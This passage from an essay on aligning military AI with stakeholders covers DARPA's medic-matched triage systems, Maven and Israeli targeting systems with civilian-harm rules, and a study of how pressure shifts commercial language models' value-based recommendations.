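3. The medic reviews decisions from an aligned system set to the close profile, a misaligned system set to the distant one, and a baseline system with no profile.
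4. The medic rates their trust in each decision-maker and chooses between pairs of them for delegation.

The team recruited 75 people from the Virginia Air National Guard and the Army's 25th Infantry Division, most of them combat medics, and reported results for 64. Alignment predicted trust only modestly, with a correlation of 0.22 when the systems matched a single attribute and 0.23 when they matched several. Correlations of that size account for only about 5% of the variation in trust ratings.

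When the medics had to choose between the aligned system and the baseline, however, they chose the aligned one 85% of the time. The two results are compatible because small differences in the same direction can produce a large majority in a forced choice but only a weak correlation across everyone's ratings. Suppose one medic rates the aligned system 3 out of 5 and the baseline 2, while a more trusting colleague rates them 5 and 4. Both prefer the aligned system, although the first medic trusts it less than the second trusts the baseline.

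The 85% measures preference for aligned systems over the baseline, not the share of decisions medics would delegate. Medics had to pick one of the two systems even if they would rather delegate to neither. Kitware, the company that built these systems, describes the programme's goal in two ways. *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action* presents it as raising that preference from 60% to 85%, which fits what McVay and colleagues measured. *Building AI That Humans Can Trust* (2026) presents it as raising the share of human decisions that people delegate to AI, which would be a much bigger achievement.

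Trust is also a poor measure of whether the decisions are good. A medic who always ranks enemy casualties last will probably trust a system that does the same. If every participant had that bias, successfully matching the system to them could still produce the 85% figure.

Some evidence suggests that the profiles capture more than answers on a screen. McVay and colleagues report that the attribute scores also predicted what participants did in virtual reality, including the order in which they treated patients and their evacuation decisions.

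### Earlier experiments and the British trials

Earlier experiments in the programme had mixed results. Cohn and colleagues tested 32 military and civilian medical staff on two attributes, priority for saving the most lives and priority for patients likely to have a good quality of life afterwards. Participants didn't know whether each decision-maker was a person or a machine. Alignment did not significantly predict trust for either attribute.

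One likely problem was that this experiment used about 12 questions per attribute, while the team's preliminary analysis suggested that an accurate profile takes 30 to 50 questions per scenario. The next experiment had clearer scenarios with a summary of each patient's injuries. This time, alignment on the number of lives saved predicted trust, but alignment on quality of life did not.

Cohn and colleagues then recalculated the second experiment's scores with a new method and found the relationship for both attributes. The new method may be better, but trying another analysis after a disappointing result also makes a chance finding more likely. A study with new participants would be a stronger test.

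In October 2025 the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), which does research for the British armed forces, ran trials of the programme's tools in Colchester and at Brize Norton. According to Dstl's *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*, the trials covered merit, affiliation, quality of life and the number of lives saved. Participants completed desktop scenarios and then a mass-casualty exercise in virtual reality. They reviewed the responses of a "medic" that was either aligned or misaligned with them, decided whether they would delegate to it, and learned only afterwards that it was an AI. Dstl's March 2026 account contains no numerical results.

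Dstl hopes that an experienced medic's principles could guide other practitioners and help them treat larger groups faster. But in the American experiment, the aligned system resembled the person delegating to it. A novice might have very different priorities from the experienced medic, and the findings would then predict that the novice would trust the system less. An army would then have to choose between a system that its novices trust and one that makes the decisions its best medics would make.

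### The patient's objection

The programme asks medics what they would do and whether they would trust the result, but the wounded have to live or die with the order of treatment. Their objection to a system of this kind could run as follows:

1. When a medic can't treat everyone at once, the order of treatment affects who survives.
2. A system fitted to one medic takes its objective from that medic's preferences.
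3. The patients' interests therefore count only as much as those preferences allow.
4. International law permits only urgent medical reasons to decide the order of treatment.
5. If the medic's preferences rest on anything else, a system that copies them faithfully has an unlawful objective.

The legal premise comes from Article 12 of the First Geneva Convention (1949), which forbids adverse distinctions based on nationality, political opinions and similar criteria. It allows priority in the order of treatment only for "urgent medical reasons", which the ICRC reads as excluding nationality. An army can't avoid the rule by asking its soldiers to consent in advance, because the Convention doesn't let the wounded renounce their rights.

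The rule still leaves some hard choices. A medic with limited supplies may have to choose between treating one patient who is close to death and three who will almost certainly survive if treated quickly. There are medical reasons for either choice, and two conscientious medics could disagree.

The search-or-stay attribute leaves similar room for judgement. Article 15 requires the parties to a conflict to search for the wounded without delay and ensure they receive adequate care, but it doesn't specify when a lone medic should leave one patient to look for another. Personal safety is also partly a medical matter, because a medic who is killed can't treat anyone else. A system could match a medic on either attribute without favouring any group of patients. It would need to limit how much caution it matched, though, because a very cautious medic might abandon patients whom a colleague could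 reach at reasonable risk.

### Merit and affiliation

The objection is much harder to answer for merit focus. In another scenario from Adams and colleagues, patient A has set off a bomb that killed and injured several people, including patient B. A is bleeding massively from the abdomen, while B has moderate bleeding from the upper arm. The baseline system prioritizes A because A's wound is more urgent, but the system with a high merit target prioritizes B because A deliberately harmed others.

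The bomber's guilt does not make B's arm more urgent. If the bomber belongs to an enemy force, Article 12 plainly requires the medic to treat A first. The article covers only armed forces and certain other groups, so it does not apply to every bomber. But the Convention also requires care for the wounded in civil wars, and the ICRC notes that a later treaty, Protocol I, extends protection to wounded civilians who refrain from hostile acts.

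Merit can also cover much more than bombings. In *ALIGN* (Ravichandran, Joy and colleagues, 2025), a car injures a thief and the person who tried to stop the theft, and a steered model treats the less seriously injured person first because of their "moral merit". A triage prompt in *DecisionFlow* (2025), which reuses attributes from the programme, allows a medic to conserve resources by withholding them from people whose "personal neglect" led to their injuries. That could include a soldier who had taken off a helmet in the heat.

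Affiliation focus seems more sympathetic, because medics live with their comrades and may feel they owe them more. Michael Gross (2015) defends a version of this view in *Caring for Compatriots*. He argues that armies fight to win, and that military necessity can sometimes justify giving their own soldiers priority, with friendship among comrades as a further reason. In his view, medics can have solid moral grounds for treating fellow soldiers first, however severe the other patients' wounds are.

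Even the article's abstract describes this position as problematic under international law. The argument from necessity also doesn't support fitting a system to an individual medic. An army's need to get its own soldiers back in action would be the same whether the medic on duty had an affiliation score of 20 or 90, so if that need were real, commanders would have to adopt the policy for all medics and defend it.

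The argument from friendship does depend on the medic, but it fits software poorly. A medic who can't leave a dying friend is under terrible pressure and may deserve leniency afterwards. That doesn't justify building the same partiality into a system that has no friends.

Dstl's version of the affiliation question is easier because it assumes that the patients' injuries are comparable, so medical urgency doesn't settle who goes first. The kidney-exchange software similarly used public preferences only to break ties. Even then, Article 12 doesn't authorize priority for a comrade. A medic could follow the order of arrival or toss a coin, and neither method would repeatedly put enemy patients last.

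### The programme's case

DARPA can reply that a system without a profile also has tendencies, which come from its developers and training data and may be harder to see than a score of 90 for affiliation focus. Hu and colleagues found such tendencies in small language models before steering them. An explicit profile at least lets an examiner ask why the system prefers one patient and test the system with another profile.

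Fitting the system to one known medic might also help with accountability. Investigators could question the medic whose profile the army used, and the army would have to explain why it trusted that medic. However, the medic may have only answered a few dozen invented dilemmas months earlier, without ever seeing the patients. Kitware describes the programme's second phase as "human-off-the-loop" delegation, in which nobody supervises each decision. If the medic had no chance to intervene, they can be held responsible only in a weak sense.

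The programme is also research, and in its answers to contractors, DARPA describes the related work on profiles as fundamental research. Studying a preference does not commit an army to acting on it. An army could instead use the same tests to find medics with a strong affiliation focus and train them to treat enemy patients impartially. DARPA has included legal and ethical advisers from the beginning, and a separate part of the programme covers policy.

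These are good reasons to allow the experiments, but they don't establish what a deployed system should match. Deployment is a real possibility. DARPA (2023) expected the framework to inform future operational systems if the research succeeded, and DARPA (2024) described the aim as algorithms that people trust to decide independently.

### Who sets the policy

*Challenging the Human-in-the-loop in Algorithmic Decision-making* (Tschiatschek, Stamboliev and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes strategic decision-makers, who choose the goals and values that an algorithm should serve, from practical decision-makers, who review its recommendations and decide individual cases. In its main example, policymakers choose software for an employment service, and caseworkers decide which job seekers get training.

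If caseworkers can ignore the software whenever they like, policymakers lose control over which values the service puts into practice. Tschiatschek and colleagues found in an experiment that even a limited number of departures from the recommendations can make a large difference. A caseworker who disagrees with the policy has to depart from the recommendation, whereas In the Moment builds the medic's preferences into it. The record may then show perfect agreement between medic and machine even when both departed from the army's policy.

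States have already set part of triage policy by joining the Geneva Conventions. Armed forces add medical doctrine, and medics apply both to particular patients. Medics need discretion to do this well, because no rule can anticipate every combination of wounds, supplies and danger. But this discretion doesn't include the authority to replace the rules.

Designers could respect this division by limiting what the system may match. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) points out that developers of steerable models must decide which attributes are acceptable and may want to disallow some. Cohn and colleagues similarly want doctrine or ethics to limit personalisation. They warn that a strong preference for quality of life could lead a system to give lower priority to patients with severe disabilities.

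One way to do this is for the system to first find the options that medical reasons support, then use the medic's profile to choose among them. The profile would cover whether to stay with a patient or search for others, and perhaps personal safety, but not patients' merit or affiliation. In the bomber scenario, only treating A passes the first step, so the medic's opinion of bombers can't change the result. If two patients have equally urgent wounds, the system would use a neutral tie-break. If the choice is between staying with a stable patient and searching the next building, it could follow the medic's usual practice.

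This would not remove every bias. A medic might consider all enemy patients dangerous, so a high score for personal safety could have nearly the same effect as affiliation focus. Testers could check for this by changing only the patients' uniforms to see whether the treatment order changes.

The restriction might also reduce trust among medics who care about merit and affiliation, since matching those attributes may account for some of the 85% preference. A direct comparison between the fully aligned version and the restricted one would show how much trust the army would lose. If medics accepted the restricted version almost as readily, there would be little reason to match the other attributes. If they didn't, the army would have reason to worry that its medics might expect triage to depend on merit or affiliation.

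McVay and colleagues also suggest using the technology as a patient advocate that takes a patient's own lifestyle and treatment priorities into account. This would give patients some influence over the objective. It could help a wounded soldier who cares more about keeping a hand than about recovering quickly, but it wouldn't settle which of two soldiers to treat first, since both would probably choose themselves.

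### The move to cyber defence

DARPA originally planned to move on from small-unit triage to mass-casualty events. By August 2025 it had added cyber defence, where experts also disagree under time pressure. Kitware's cyber defence work involves trade-offs between confidentiality (keeping data secret), integrity (keeping data correct) and availability (keeping systems running). Its researchers are testing autonomous agents in simulated networks.

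If an intruder reaches a server that holds an army's supply records, disconnecting the server protects the records but may leave a convoy without instructions. One defender would disconnect it immediately, while another would keep it running and watch the intruder. A system fitted to either defender could act within seconds.

The Geneva rule on treatment doesn't apply to defending a server, so there is more room for different priorities. But the people who depend on the server still bear the consequences of the defender's preference. The army can decide in advance which services must stay available and let defenders handle the cases it didn't foresee, so it has less need to copy one defender's priorities.

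## Target recommendation in war: civilians who are never consulted

The Geneva Convention gives wounded enemies some protection from a medic's preferences, although nobody asks them how triage software should work. Civilians living near a military target also rely on the law. No army asks them what its targeting software should aim at, and the need for secrecy that limited the convoy team would make asking even harder here.

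Target-recommendation systems find people or places an army could attack, rank them, or suggest a weapon. Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024), in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, list steps such as identifying, tracking, vetting and approving a target, and software can help with each. They add that outsiders can rarely establish what a system contributed to a particular attack. Most public knowledge of these systems comes from official statements and journalists' unnamed sources, and the two often conflict.

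| Stakeholder | Main interest | How it reaches the objective |
|---|---|---|
| Commanders | Useful targets, in time to strike them | They set priorities and approve strikes |
| Their own troops | Removing threats early | Through their commanders |
| Analysts | Enough time to check each target | As users, they can report problems |
| Civilians near targets | Surviving, and keeping their homes, schools and hospitals | Through law, casualty limits and civilian-harm offices |
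| Opposing fighters | Being able to surrender, and care when wounded | Through law |

The first three groups belong to the organisation that buys the software, so they can ask for changes. Civilians depend on rules that other people write and apply.

### Maven in the war with Iran

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran. American forces used the Maven Smart System, which the software company Palantir builds for the Pentagon. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how the system works. Maven puts data from many sensors on one map. Image-recognition models draw yellow boxes around possible targets in satellite or drone footage. The user selects a target, compares the weapons that could reach it and orders the strike in the same program. An algorithm can rank the weapons, and language models can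 propose courses of action.

Maven's users include the Pentagon's Joint Staff, the regional commands, intelligence agencies and NATO allies. It had more than 20,000 users in May 2025, and CSIS estimates about 80,000 in 2026 by extrapolating from Palantir's growth claims.

The published measures of success mostly concern speed and volume. According to CSIS, Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times what was possible before. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, a cell of about 20 people performed as well as a cell of more than 2,000 did in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Vision of Humanity cites the military's count of more than 13,000 targets by 9 April.

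Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands American forces in the Middle East, gave the official position on 11 March, saying that AI tools sift data in seconds but "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran* notes that he didn't name the tools. The link to Maven comes from press reports and analysts.

None of these figures is an error rate, but Katrina Manson reported accuracy rates in Bloomberg in February 2024. Soldiers in an American corps correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, while Maven did so about 60% of the time, and less than 30% in snow. Maven has improved a great deal since then, so these rates are a poor guide to its accuracy in Iran, but they show that the army can measure accuracy when it chooses to.

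For someone living near a target, a smaller staff can also mean less human attention to the decision to strike it, so a measure that rewards staff savings rewards that loss too, unless something else protects the time spent on each target. A thousand targets a day is one every 86 seconds. If 20 people did all the checking, around the clock without breaks, each target would get about 29 minutes of one person's time. With 2,000 people, it would get 48 hours. This isn't an estimate of what happened, because the war involved many more than 20 people and staff had prepared many targets years earlier.

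Still, there is a serious military case for Maven. During the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, drones recorded footage that nobody watched. A commercial satellite company told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of its images. Drew Cukor, the retired colonel who first led the project, recalls that analysts used to spend 97% of their time assembling data and 3% analysing it. Unwatched footage may include children walking into a building, so software that finds them could save their lives.

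Speed also protects troops and people within range of enemy missiles. General Dan Caine, the most senior American officer, said on 10 March that Iranian drone attacks had fallen by 83% and ballistic missile attacks by 90% since the war began. The whole decline can't be attributed to Maven, because Iran may also have been saving missiles or running out of them. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports that officials value the speed because it stops Iran from rebuilding, while many observers fear that it leaves too little time for human oversight.

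Both sides can be right, because an army can use the hours it saves to check each target more carefully or to strike more targets. The designers of ACAS X had a similar choice between fewer collisions and fewer alerts, and they published results for both, while the figures for Maven cover only one of the two options.

### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, a strike destroyed a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, killing more than 150 people, most of them children. Iranian authorities said at least 175 people died, according to Human Rights Watch (2026).

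The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told Congress that the United States doesn't target civilians and would investigate. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), President Trump said in June that nothing he had seen pointed to American responsibility, but also that the Pentagon's report was something he had not read. Israel denied any role, and its officials told The Washington Post (2026) that nobody had cross-checked the target with them.

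Press accounts largely agree that American officers took the building's coordinates from outdated intelligence. It had once been part of an Iranian Revolutionary Guard naval base. The Decoder, summarising the Los Angeles Times, reports that an analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier, but the note went unread and the military's systems didn't exchange the information. Three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform had repeatedly displayed warnings to recheck old intelligence. Officials ignored them for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

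Accounts differ on whether AI contributed. In March, Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cited former military leaders who thought the site probably came from a target list people had compiled over decades. In September, Bloomberg described an unreleased Pentagon review that listed overreliance on AI as one of several causes, along with old images, flawed intelligence and staff cuts. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) relays these findings, but its headline makes AI sound like the only cause.

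The two accounts are compatible. People may have put the school on the list long before the war, then relied on software to get through the list too quickly to notice it. The later account deserves more weight on this point because its sources took part in the review, but no one can check this unless the Pentagon publishes the review.

If CNN's sources are right, the platform gave the correct warning, but an officer in a hurry can ignore a warning. The designers could instead have set a limit on the age of the intelligence, so that a target past the limit dropped off the list until someone rechecked it. This would have removed many targets from the list on the first day, perhaps including missile launchers that threatened the army's own troops. Designers therefore partly settle the conflict between speed and care when they choose between a warning and a block.

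The planners also didn't know that the building was a school, which any parent in Minab could have told them. Legal protection for schools doesn't help if the people applying the law don't know which buildings are schools.

### Gospel and Lavender in Gaza

The Israeli army's Gospel system recommends buildings and other sites to attack. In 2023 Aviv Kochavi, the army's former chief of staff, gave the news site Ynet figures that, like the American ones, measure volume. He said the army used to produce 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that in the 2021 war a machine had produced 100 in a day.

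Yuval Abraham described a second system, Lavender, in April 2024 in +972, an Israeli-Palestinian magazine, based on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They said that Lavender had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that staff had often spent about 20 seconds reviewing each target before a strike, mainly to confirm that the target was male. In a manual check of several hundred names, the system had been right about 90% of the time. A third system, Where's Daddy?, alerted staff when a targeted man entered his family's home.

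The army denied using AI to identify militants or predict whether a person is one. It described its software as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said that analysts examine each target independently.

Part of this dispute may be about words. Wood and colleagues separate systems that process intelligence from systems that nominate targets, and a database that scores people could be either, depending on what analysts do with the scores. The army's description is fair if analysts reject a third of the names after a long check, but if they reject almost none after 20 seconds, the database is nominating targets. The army could help settle the matter by publishing how many names its analysts reject, since the public now has only detailed claims from anonymous insiders and a general denial.

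### Representation through three legal duties

Civilians enter the system's objective mainly through three duties in the law of war, which Protocol I of 1977 sets out most fully. The United States and Israel haven't joined the protocol, but both accept that distinction and proportionality bind every state.

The principle of distinction, which Cummings called discrimination, rules out targeting civilians and civilian objects such as schools. In a recommender, it works as a threshold that no military benefit can outweigh. A weighted sum would not enforce this threshold, even with a heavy penalty for civilian deaths, because a valuable enough target could always outweigh the penalty.

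Proportionality forbids incidental civilian harm that is excessive relative to the military advantage. The two have no common unit, and the treaty doesn't specify how much harm a given advantage can justify.

Precaution requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify the target, to choose weapons and methods that reduce civilian harm, and to call off an attack if the target turns out to be civilian. If several targets offer a similar military advantage, Protocol I also requires attackers to choose the one that endangers civilians least. That is a priority order, with civilian safety deciding between near ties. (The United States disputes that this last rule binds states outside the treaty.)

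A designer can check whether a system displays the information these duties require. In Maven's public demonstrations, users compare weapons by time to strike, distance and fuel. Maven can also show where civilians are, but the demonstrated comparison has no column for the harm each weapon would do to them. An officer who wants to choose the weapon least harmful to civilians has to get that information elsewhere.

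Law has some advantages over consultation. It protects civilians without requiring them to win a vote or speak to the army that may bomb them, and it gives the same protection to people whom the army's own public hates. But a treaty from 1977 doesn't include current local facts, such as that a clinic moved last month or that people queue for bread at six in the morning, so someone has to find these out for every target.

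### A casualty limit as a threshold

Some armies apply proportionality through a numerical threshold for expected civilian deaths. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American commanders needed the defence secretary's approval for any air strike likely to kill more than 30 civilians. Michael Gordon reported in the New York Times that commanders proposed more than 50 such strikes and the secretary approved them all.

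In December 2024 a New York Times investigation by Patrick Kingsley, Natan Odenheimer and colleagues reported that, within hours of the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, an Israeli order let mid-ranking officers approve strikes that endangered up to 20 civilians each. A further order capped the total at 500 civilians a day, but the army dropped this cap two days later. It tightened some of the rules in November 2023, though they remained looser than before the war. The army acknowledged that its rules had changed but said its forces had kept to the law. Abraham's sources gave similar figures of 15 or 20 civilians for a junior militant and, on several occasions, more than 100 for a senior commander.

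Armies rarely publish their current limits. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) cites more than a dozen current and former national security staff who said the Trump administration had lowered the level of authorisation needed for lethal force and broadened the categories of targets.

A limit on expected civilian deaths per strike does not limit the total. Suppose an army allows up to 5 expected civilian deaths per strike, and the average is 2. At 20 strikes a day, it expects to kill 40 civilians a day. A recommender then raises the number of strikes to 200 a day. Every strike still meets the limit and the average is still 2, but the expected total is now 400 a day. To bring the total back to 40, the army would have to cut the average to 0.2 per strike.

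The real total could be higher for two reasons. First, if strikes kill twice as many civilians as the software estimates, a limit of 5 allows 10 in practice. Second, the estimate may count only bystanders. If each of the 200 strikes aims at one person and 10% of those people are civilians whom the system has mistaken for fighters, 20 more civilians die each day who are not included in the estimate.

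Extra targets are also likely to be less valuable, because a sensible army strikes the most important ones first. The harm that proportionality allows should therefore fall as the army works down the list, but a fixed limit stays at 5.

A daily cap like the one Israel briefly had limits the total across all strikes. At an average of 2 civilians per strike, a cap of 500 allows 250 strikes, so officers have to decide which ones are worth it. But they may also treat whatever is left in the evening as available to use. The law requires each attack to be proportionate but doesn't limit the campaign's running total, so an army could meet that requirement 200 times a day.

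A limit becomes more dangerous when officers treat it as permission. The table compares a limit of 5 with a judgement of each case.

| Proposed strike | Expected civilian deaths | Under a limit of 5 | Judged on its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rocket launcher about to fire at a crowded town | 7 | Refuse or ask a superior | Probably lawful |
| Low-ranking fighter at home with his family | 4 | Approve | Probably excessive |
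| Ammunition store next to a shop that closes at night | 4 by day, 0 by night | Approve | Wait until night, if the ammunition will still be there |

The limit is too strict for the launcher and too lenient for the other two. It can still be useful if it is set low and used to trigger review by a senior officer, provided that an estimate below it is not treated as approval. Software can encourage either use. A green tick beside "4" suggests that no further review is needed, while a screen that prompts the user to enter the military advantage and any safer alternatives encourages further assessment.

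### Offices that speak for civilians

From 2022 the Pentagon's Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response programme also placed staff in the regional commands whose job was to consider civilians. They were meant to map in real time where civilians were, and in some cases they argued against proposed strikes. They were probably the closest thing civilians had to a representative inside the targeting process, although civilians hadn't chosen them and mostly didn't know they existed.

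In early 2025 Hegseth asked senior commanders whether to cut 65% of the civilian-protection programme's staff, keep only a small office in Washington or abolish the programme. Nine chose the smallest cut and two asked to keep everything, according to ProPublica's *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (2026). Central Command, which later ran the war with Iran, warned of an "increased risk of target misidentification". By the time of that war, the programme had shrunk from nearly 200 people to about two dozen. Central Command's part of it had gone from 16 people to one, though the command had said it needed at least nine.

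Turse (2026) reports in *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* that the programme's research and training centre went from 40 staff to nine. The centre developed an AI assistant to speed up its assessments. Two officials told Turse that the remaining staff can't investigate major incidents such as Minab.

The DoD Inspector General (2026), the Pentagon's internal watchdog, found that by February 2025 the department had mostly completed seven of the programme's 11 objectives and partly completed the other four. The department then reversed some of this progress, and by the end of September it had fully met none of the objectives. Funding ended for a civilian-harm database that was due to begin operating that October.

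These cuts may also be unlawful. Federal law requires the Pentagon to have a policy on civilian casualties that includes a way for the public to report them and regular contact with outside organisations. This gives civilians at least a chance to be heard after a strike. The DoD Inspector General concluded that the department "may not comply" with its policy. Just Security's *Congress Can Act Now on U.S. DoD Inspector's Report* and a campaigner who spoke to The Intercept (2026) go further and call this a violation. The Pentagon's policy chief rejected the inspector's recommendation for a plan to ensure compliance.

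The evidence suggests but does not prove that the cuts led to deaths. Central Command predicted more misidentified targets, and a year later a strike hit a misidentified school. The prediction is more credible because it came from officers who wanted their strikes to succeed. But one strike isn't enough to establish whether a full staff would have caught the error, and the outdated intelligence came from another agency.

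The cuts also make it harder to learn from mistakes. The Pentagon acknowledges that its operations killed 153 civilians in 2025, but CBS News' *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026) notes that this count excludes its air strikes on boats in the Caribbean and the Pacific. Zahn's *2025 Civilian Casualties Report Reveals U.S. Civilian Protection Gaps* (2026) finds dozens of other victims missing. If a military doesn't know how many people its strikes killed, it can't tell whether its software's estimates are too low.

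The programme may partly return. In April 2026 the policy chief proposed rebuilding it with 70 full-time staff, and the commanders supported this. In August, ProPublica described a revival as possible. *US absent as western powers meet on wartime protections for civilians* (Allam and Rose, 2026) reports that allied governments met at NATO headquarters in September to discuss protecting civilians in war, and that the United States, which had co-founded the group, sent no delegation.

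### Does the law settle the conflict?

Some people would say that states already settled the conflict when they made the law. On this view, the designers' job is to implement that law faithfully, and asking stakeholders how much civilians matter would be pointless or even harmful, since they might answer "less than the law requires".

This is right about the most important point, which is that a school is off limits whatever a commander prefers. Nobody has to survey the residents of Minab to learn that. Human Rights Watch accordingly treats the strike as a failure to take all feasible precautions, even if nobody intended to hit children.

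But a recommender needs a numerical cut-off, and no treaty specifies a percentage for "feasible", "excessive" or "doubt". Suppose a system scores the men in a city by how likely they are to be fighters. With a high cut-off it lists 2,000 men, of whom 1,900 (95%) are fighters. With a lower one it lists 6,000, of whom 4,200 (70%) are fighters. The lower cut-off adds 4,000 men, and 1,700 of them are civilians. Only about 58% of the added men are fighters, although a commander who looks at the average sees 70%.

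Protocol I requires attackers who are in doubt to presume that a person is a civilian, and that a school or a home isn't in military use. In 2023 the Pentagon added a similar presumption to its manual on the law of war. Neither text specifies how much doubt triggers the presumption. When Britain joined the protocol, it declared that the rule applies only to substantial doubt and doesn't override a commander's duty to protect the troops.

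The remaining question is how much risk soldiers should accept to spare civilians. Suppose an air strike on a building would kill an expected 6 civilians and no soldiers, while a ground raid would kill an expected 1 civilian and 0.5 soldiers. Choosing the air strike means accepting 5 more expected civilian deaths to avoid 0.5 expected soldier deaths, or 10 civilians per soldier. A system that ranks options only by risk to its own side would recommend the air strike even if it were expected to kill 60 civilians.

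Philosophers disagree about how to weigh soldiers' lives against civilians' lives. Asa Kasher and Amos Yadlin argued in 2005, in *Military Ethics of Fighting Terror*, that a state owes more to its own soldiers than to civilians outside its control. Avishai Margalit and Michael Walzer replied in 2009 that soldiers should take the same care around foreign civilians as they would around their own. Neither view gives designers a number to use, but Margalit and Walzer's fits the purpose of distinction better, because soldiers carry weapons and may legally be attacked, while the civilians have done nothing to lose their protection.

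So the second position, that designers settle what the law leaves open, is closer to how these systems work, but it overstates the designers' freedom. The law rules out the extremes and leaves a range between them. A cut-off at which most of the added names belonged to civilians could hardly count as resolving doubt in their favour, and a target list that nobody had checked for ten years would fail any serious reading of "feasible".

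It also matters who chooses within that range. If a supplier ships Maven or a similar system with a default confidence level and nobody changes it, an engineer has made a choice that affects how many civilians the army will mistake for fighters. Commanders answer for the attacks, so they should set the level themselves and sign for it. Military lawyers and civilian-harm staff could then question the choice before the war, when there is time.

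### The Red Cross's recommendations

The ICRC published its recommendations in 2024 in *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, with a study by the researcher Arthur Holland Michel. It says people must make the legal judgements, such as whether a target is lawful or the expected harm is excessive. They may use software to inform these judgements, but relying on a single output is unlikely to meet their legal duties. The ICRC is especially cautious about tools that recommend actions or make predictions.

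It asks armies to design and use systems so that people can understand and challenge the outputs, check them against another source and have enough time to deliberate. This is harder when one program combines many steps. When separate people identify a target, vet it and choose a weapon, each of them can notice something wrong. If software does all three and presents a single plan, the user may only be able to approve or reject it as a whole.

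A check against a second, recent source might well have saved the school in Minab. The demand for time is harder to meet, because armies buy these systems largely to save time. The ICRC points out that armies have recognised "tactical patience", or slowing down, as a way to reduce civilian casualties, but it doesn't say how much time a decision needs.

An army could set a minimum review time for each target. If one person had to spend 30 minutes on each, 20 reviewers working around the clock could approve at most 960 targets a day, even if the software proposed 10,000. The rule would need an exception for cases such as a rocket launcher about to fire, and an officer who used the exception should have to record why. Unlike a casualty limit, the minimum would become more restrictive as the software got faster, because the extra recommendations would have to wait for a reviewer.

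## Commercial language models in military use: values set by the supplier

A force has less control over decision support built on a commercial language model than over a target recommender whose cut-off a commander can change. The same language model can summarise reports, compare plans and draft orders, so the force does not have to build a separate system for each task. But the model's maker has already trained it to favour some answers over others, and sells it under terms that forbid some uses. The maker has therefore fixed part of the system's objective before the force chooses its stakeholders.

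Stakeholder methods don't deal well with a supplier whose own values shape a system's advice. The British tool counts the supplier as a creator, and the textbook *Designing for Values* leaves it out. LaCroix (2026) argues in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* that a system can work almost perfectly for one group to the detriment of others, so designers should ask for whom it is aligned, how well, and what is sacrificed for that alignment. For a military model, the supplier, the force and the people near its operations could each answer differently.

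### How far a buyer can move a model

In *Behavioural feasible set*, Park (2026) defines the term as the range of recommendations a model can realistically produce once its maker has configured it. The buyer can shift the model's recommendations within this set by changing the instructions or workflow, and users can do so by changing their questions, but only someone who can retrain the model can enlarge the set.

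To measure this, Park asks a model the same question many times in neutral words and records p₀, the share of answers that recommend option B. New instructions change this share to p. The set contains every p whose distance from p₀ stays within a budget, κ. Park measures the distance with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which for two options is

d(p‖p₀) = p ln(p/p₀) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − p₀))

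Reversing the recommendation means pushing the share of B below one half, which requires a budget of at least d(½‖p₀). That minimum is about 0.51 if the model recommends B 90% of the time, 1.61 at 99%, and 2.76 at 99.9%. Engineers don't enter the budget as a setting, so nobody can look it up. Park infers how tight it is from the model's answers.

### Before and after alignment training

Alignment training is further training that developers use to push a model towards values such as safety and honesty. Park compared a small version of Meta's Llama model before and after this stage, and also tested small commercial models from OpenAI (GPT-5 mini) and Anthropic (Claude Haiku 4.5). The Llama model tested after alignment training had also learned to follow instructions, so the comparison measures the combined effect of both changes.

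Park gave the models 20 business dilemmas. In one, contamination at a food factory is below the legal limit but rising, and the company can either keep producing while it monitors the problem or halt production to find the source. In each dilemma, one option fits values that AI companies publish for their models, and the other helps the business. Park presented each dilemma 50 times in neutral words, then 50 times under each of three pressures towards the business option: shareholder returns, a financial crisis and competition.

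The averages and reversals below cover only the dilemmas in which a model chose the value-based option at least half the time before any pressure.

| Model | Dilemmas covered | Average share choosing the value-based option, neutral wording | Same share under pressure | Reversals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama before alignment training | 10 of 20 | 58% | 43% | 20 of 30 |
| Llama after alignment training | 19 of 20 | 92% | 82% | 5 of 57 |
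| GPT | 20 of 20 | 100% | 74% | 15 of 60 |
| Claude | 20 of 20 | 100% | 98% | 1 of 60 |

Training clearly changed Llama's starting point, but it is less clear that it made the model more rigid. Pressure moved the average by 15 percentage points before training and by 10 points after it, and on Park's measure of distance the two shifts are about equal (roughly 0.05 each). The untrained version reversed more often largely because it started close to one half. Fifty answers give only a rough estimate, so chance alone could produce some reversals near that point. Either way, a buyer would notice that the trained model rarely changes its recommendation.

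The choice of supplier also matters. In dilemmas about harm to third parties, GPT reversed its choice under 7 of 9 pressures and Claude under 1 of 9. Neither model reversed its choice in dilemmas about physical safety or honesty.

Park's study doesn't establish its conclusion that better prompting can't solve the problem. Park deliberately kept the prompts short, whereas an army could supply pages of doctrine and worked examples. Resisting pressure can also be good advice, since the threat of bankruptcy doesn't make contaminated food any safer.

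### Which stakeholders come first

In a second task, the two versions of Llama ranked five stakeholders in eight business decisions, such as how to cut costs. Each version produced 400 rankings. Park turned these into weights with a Borda count. The Dutch panels also used a Borda count, but Park gave more points for higher places. The weights add up to 1, so equal treatment would give each stakeholder 0.20.

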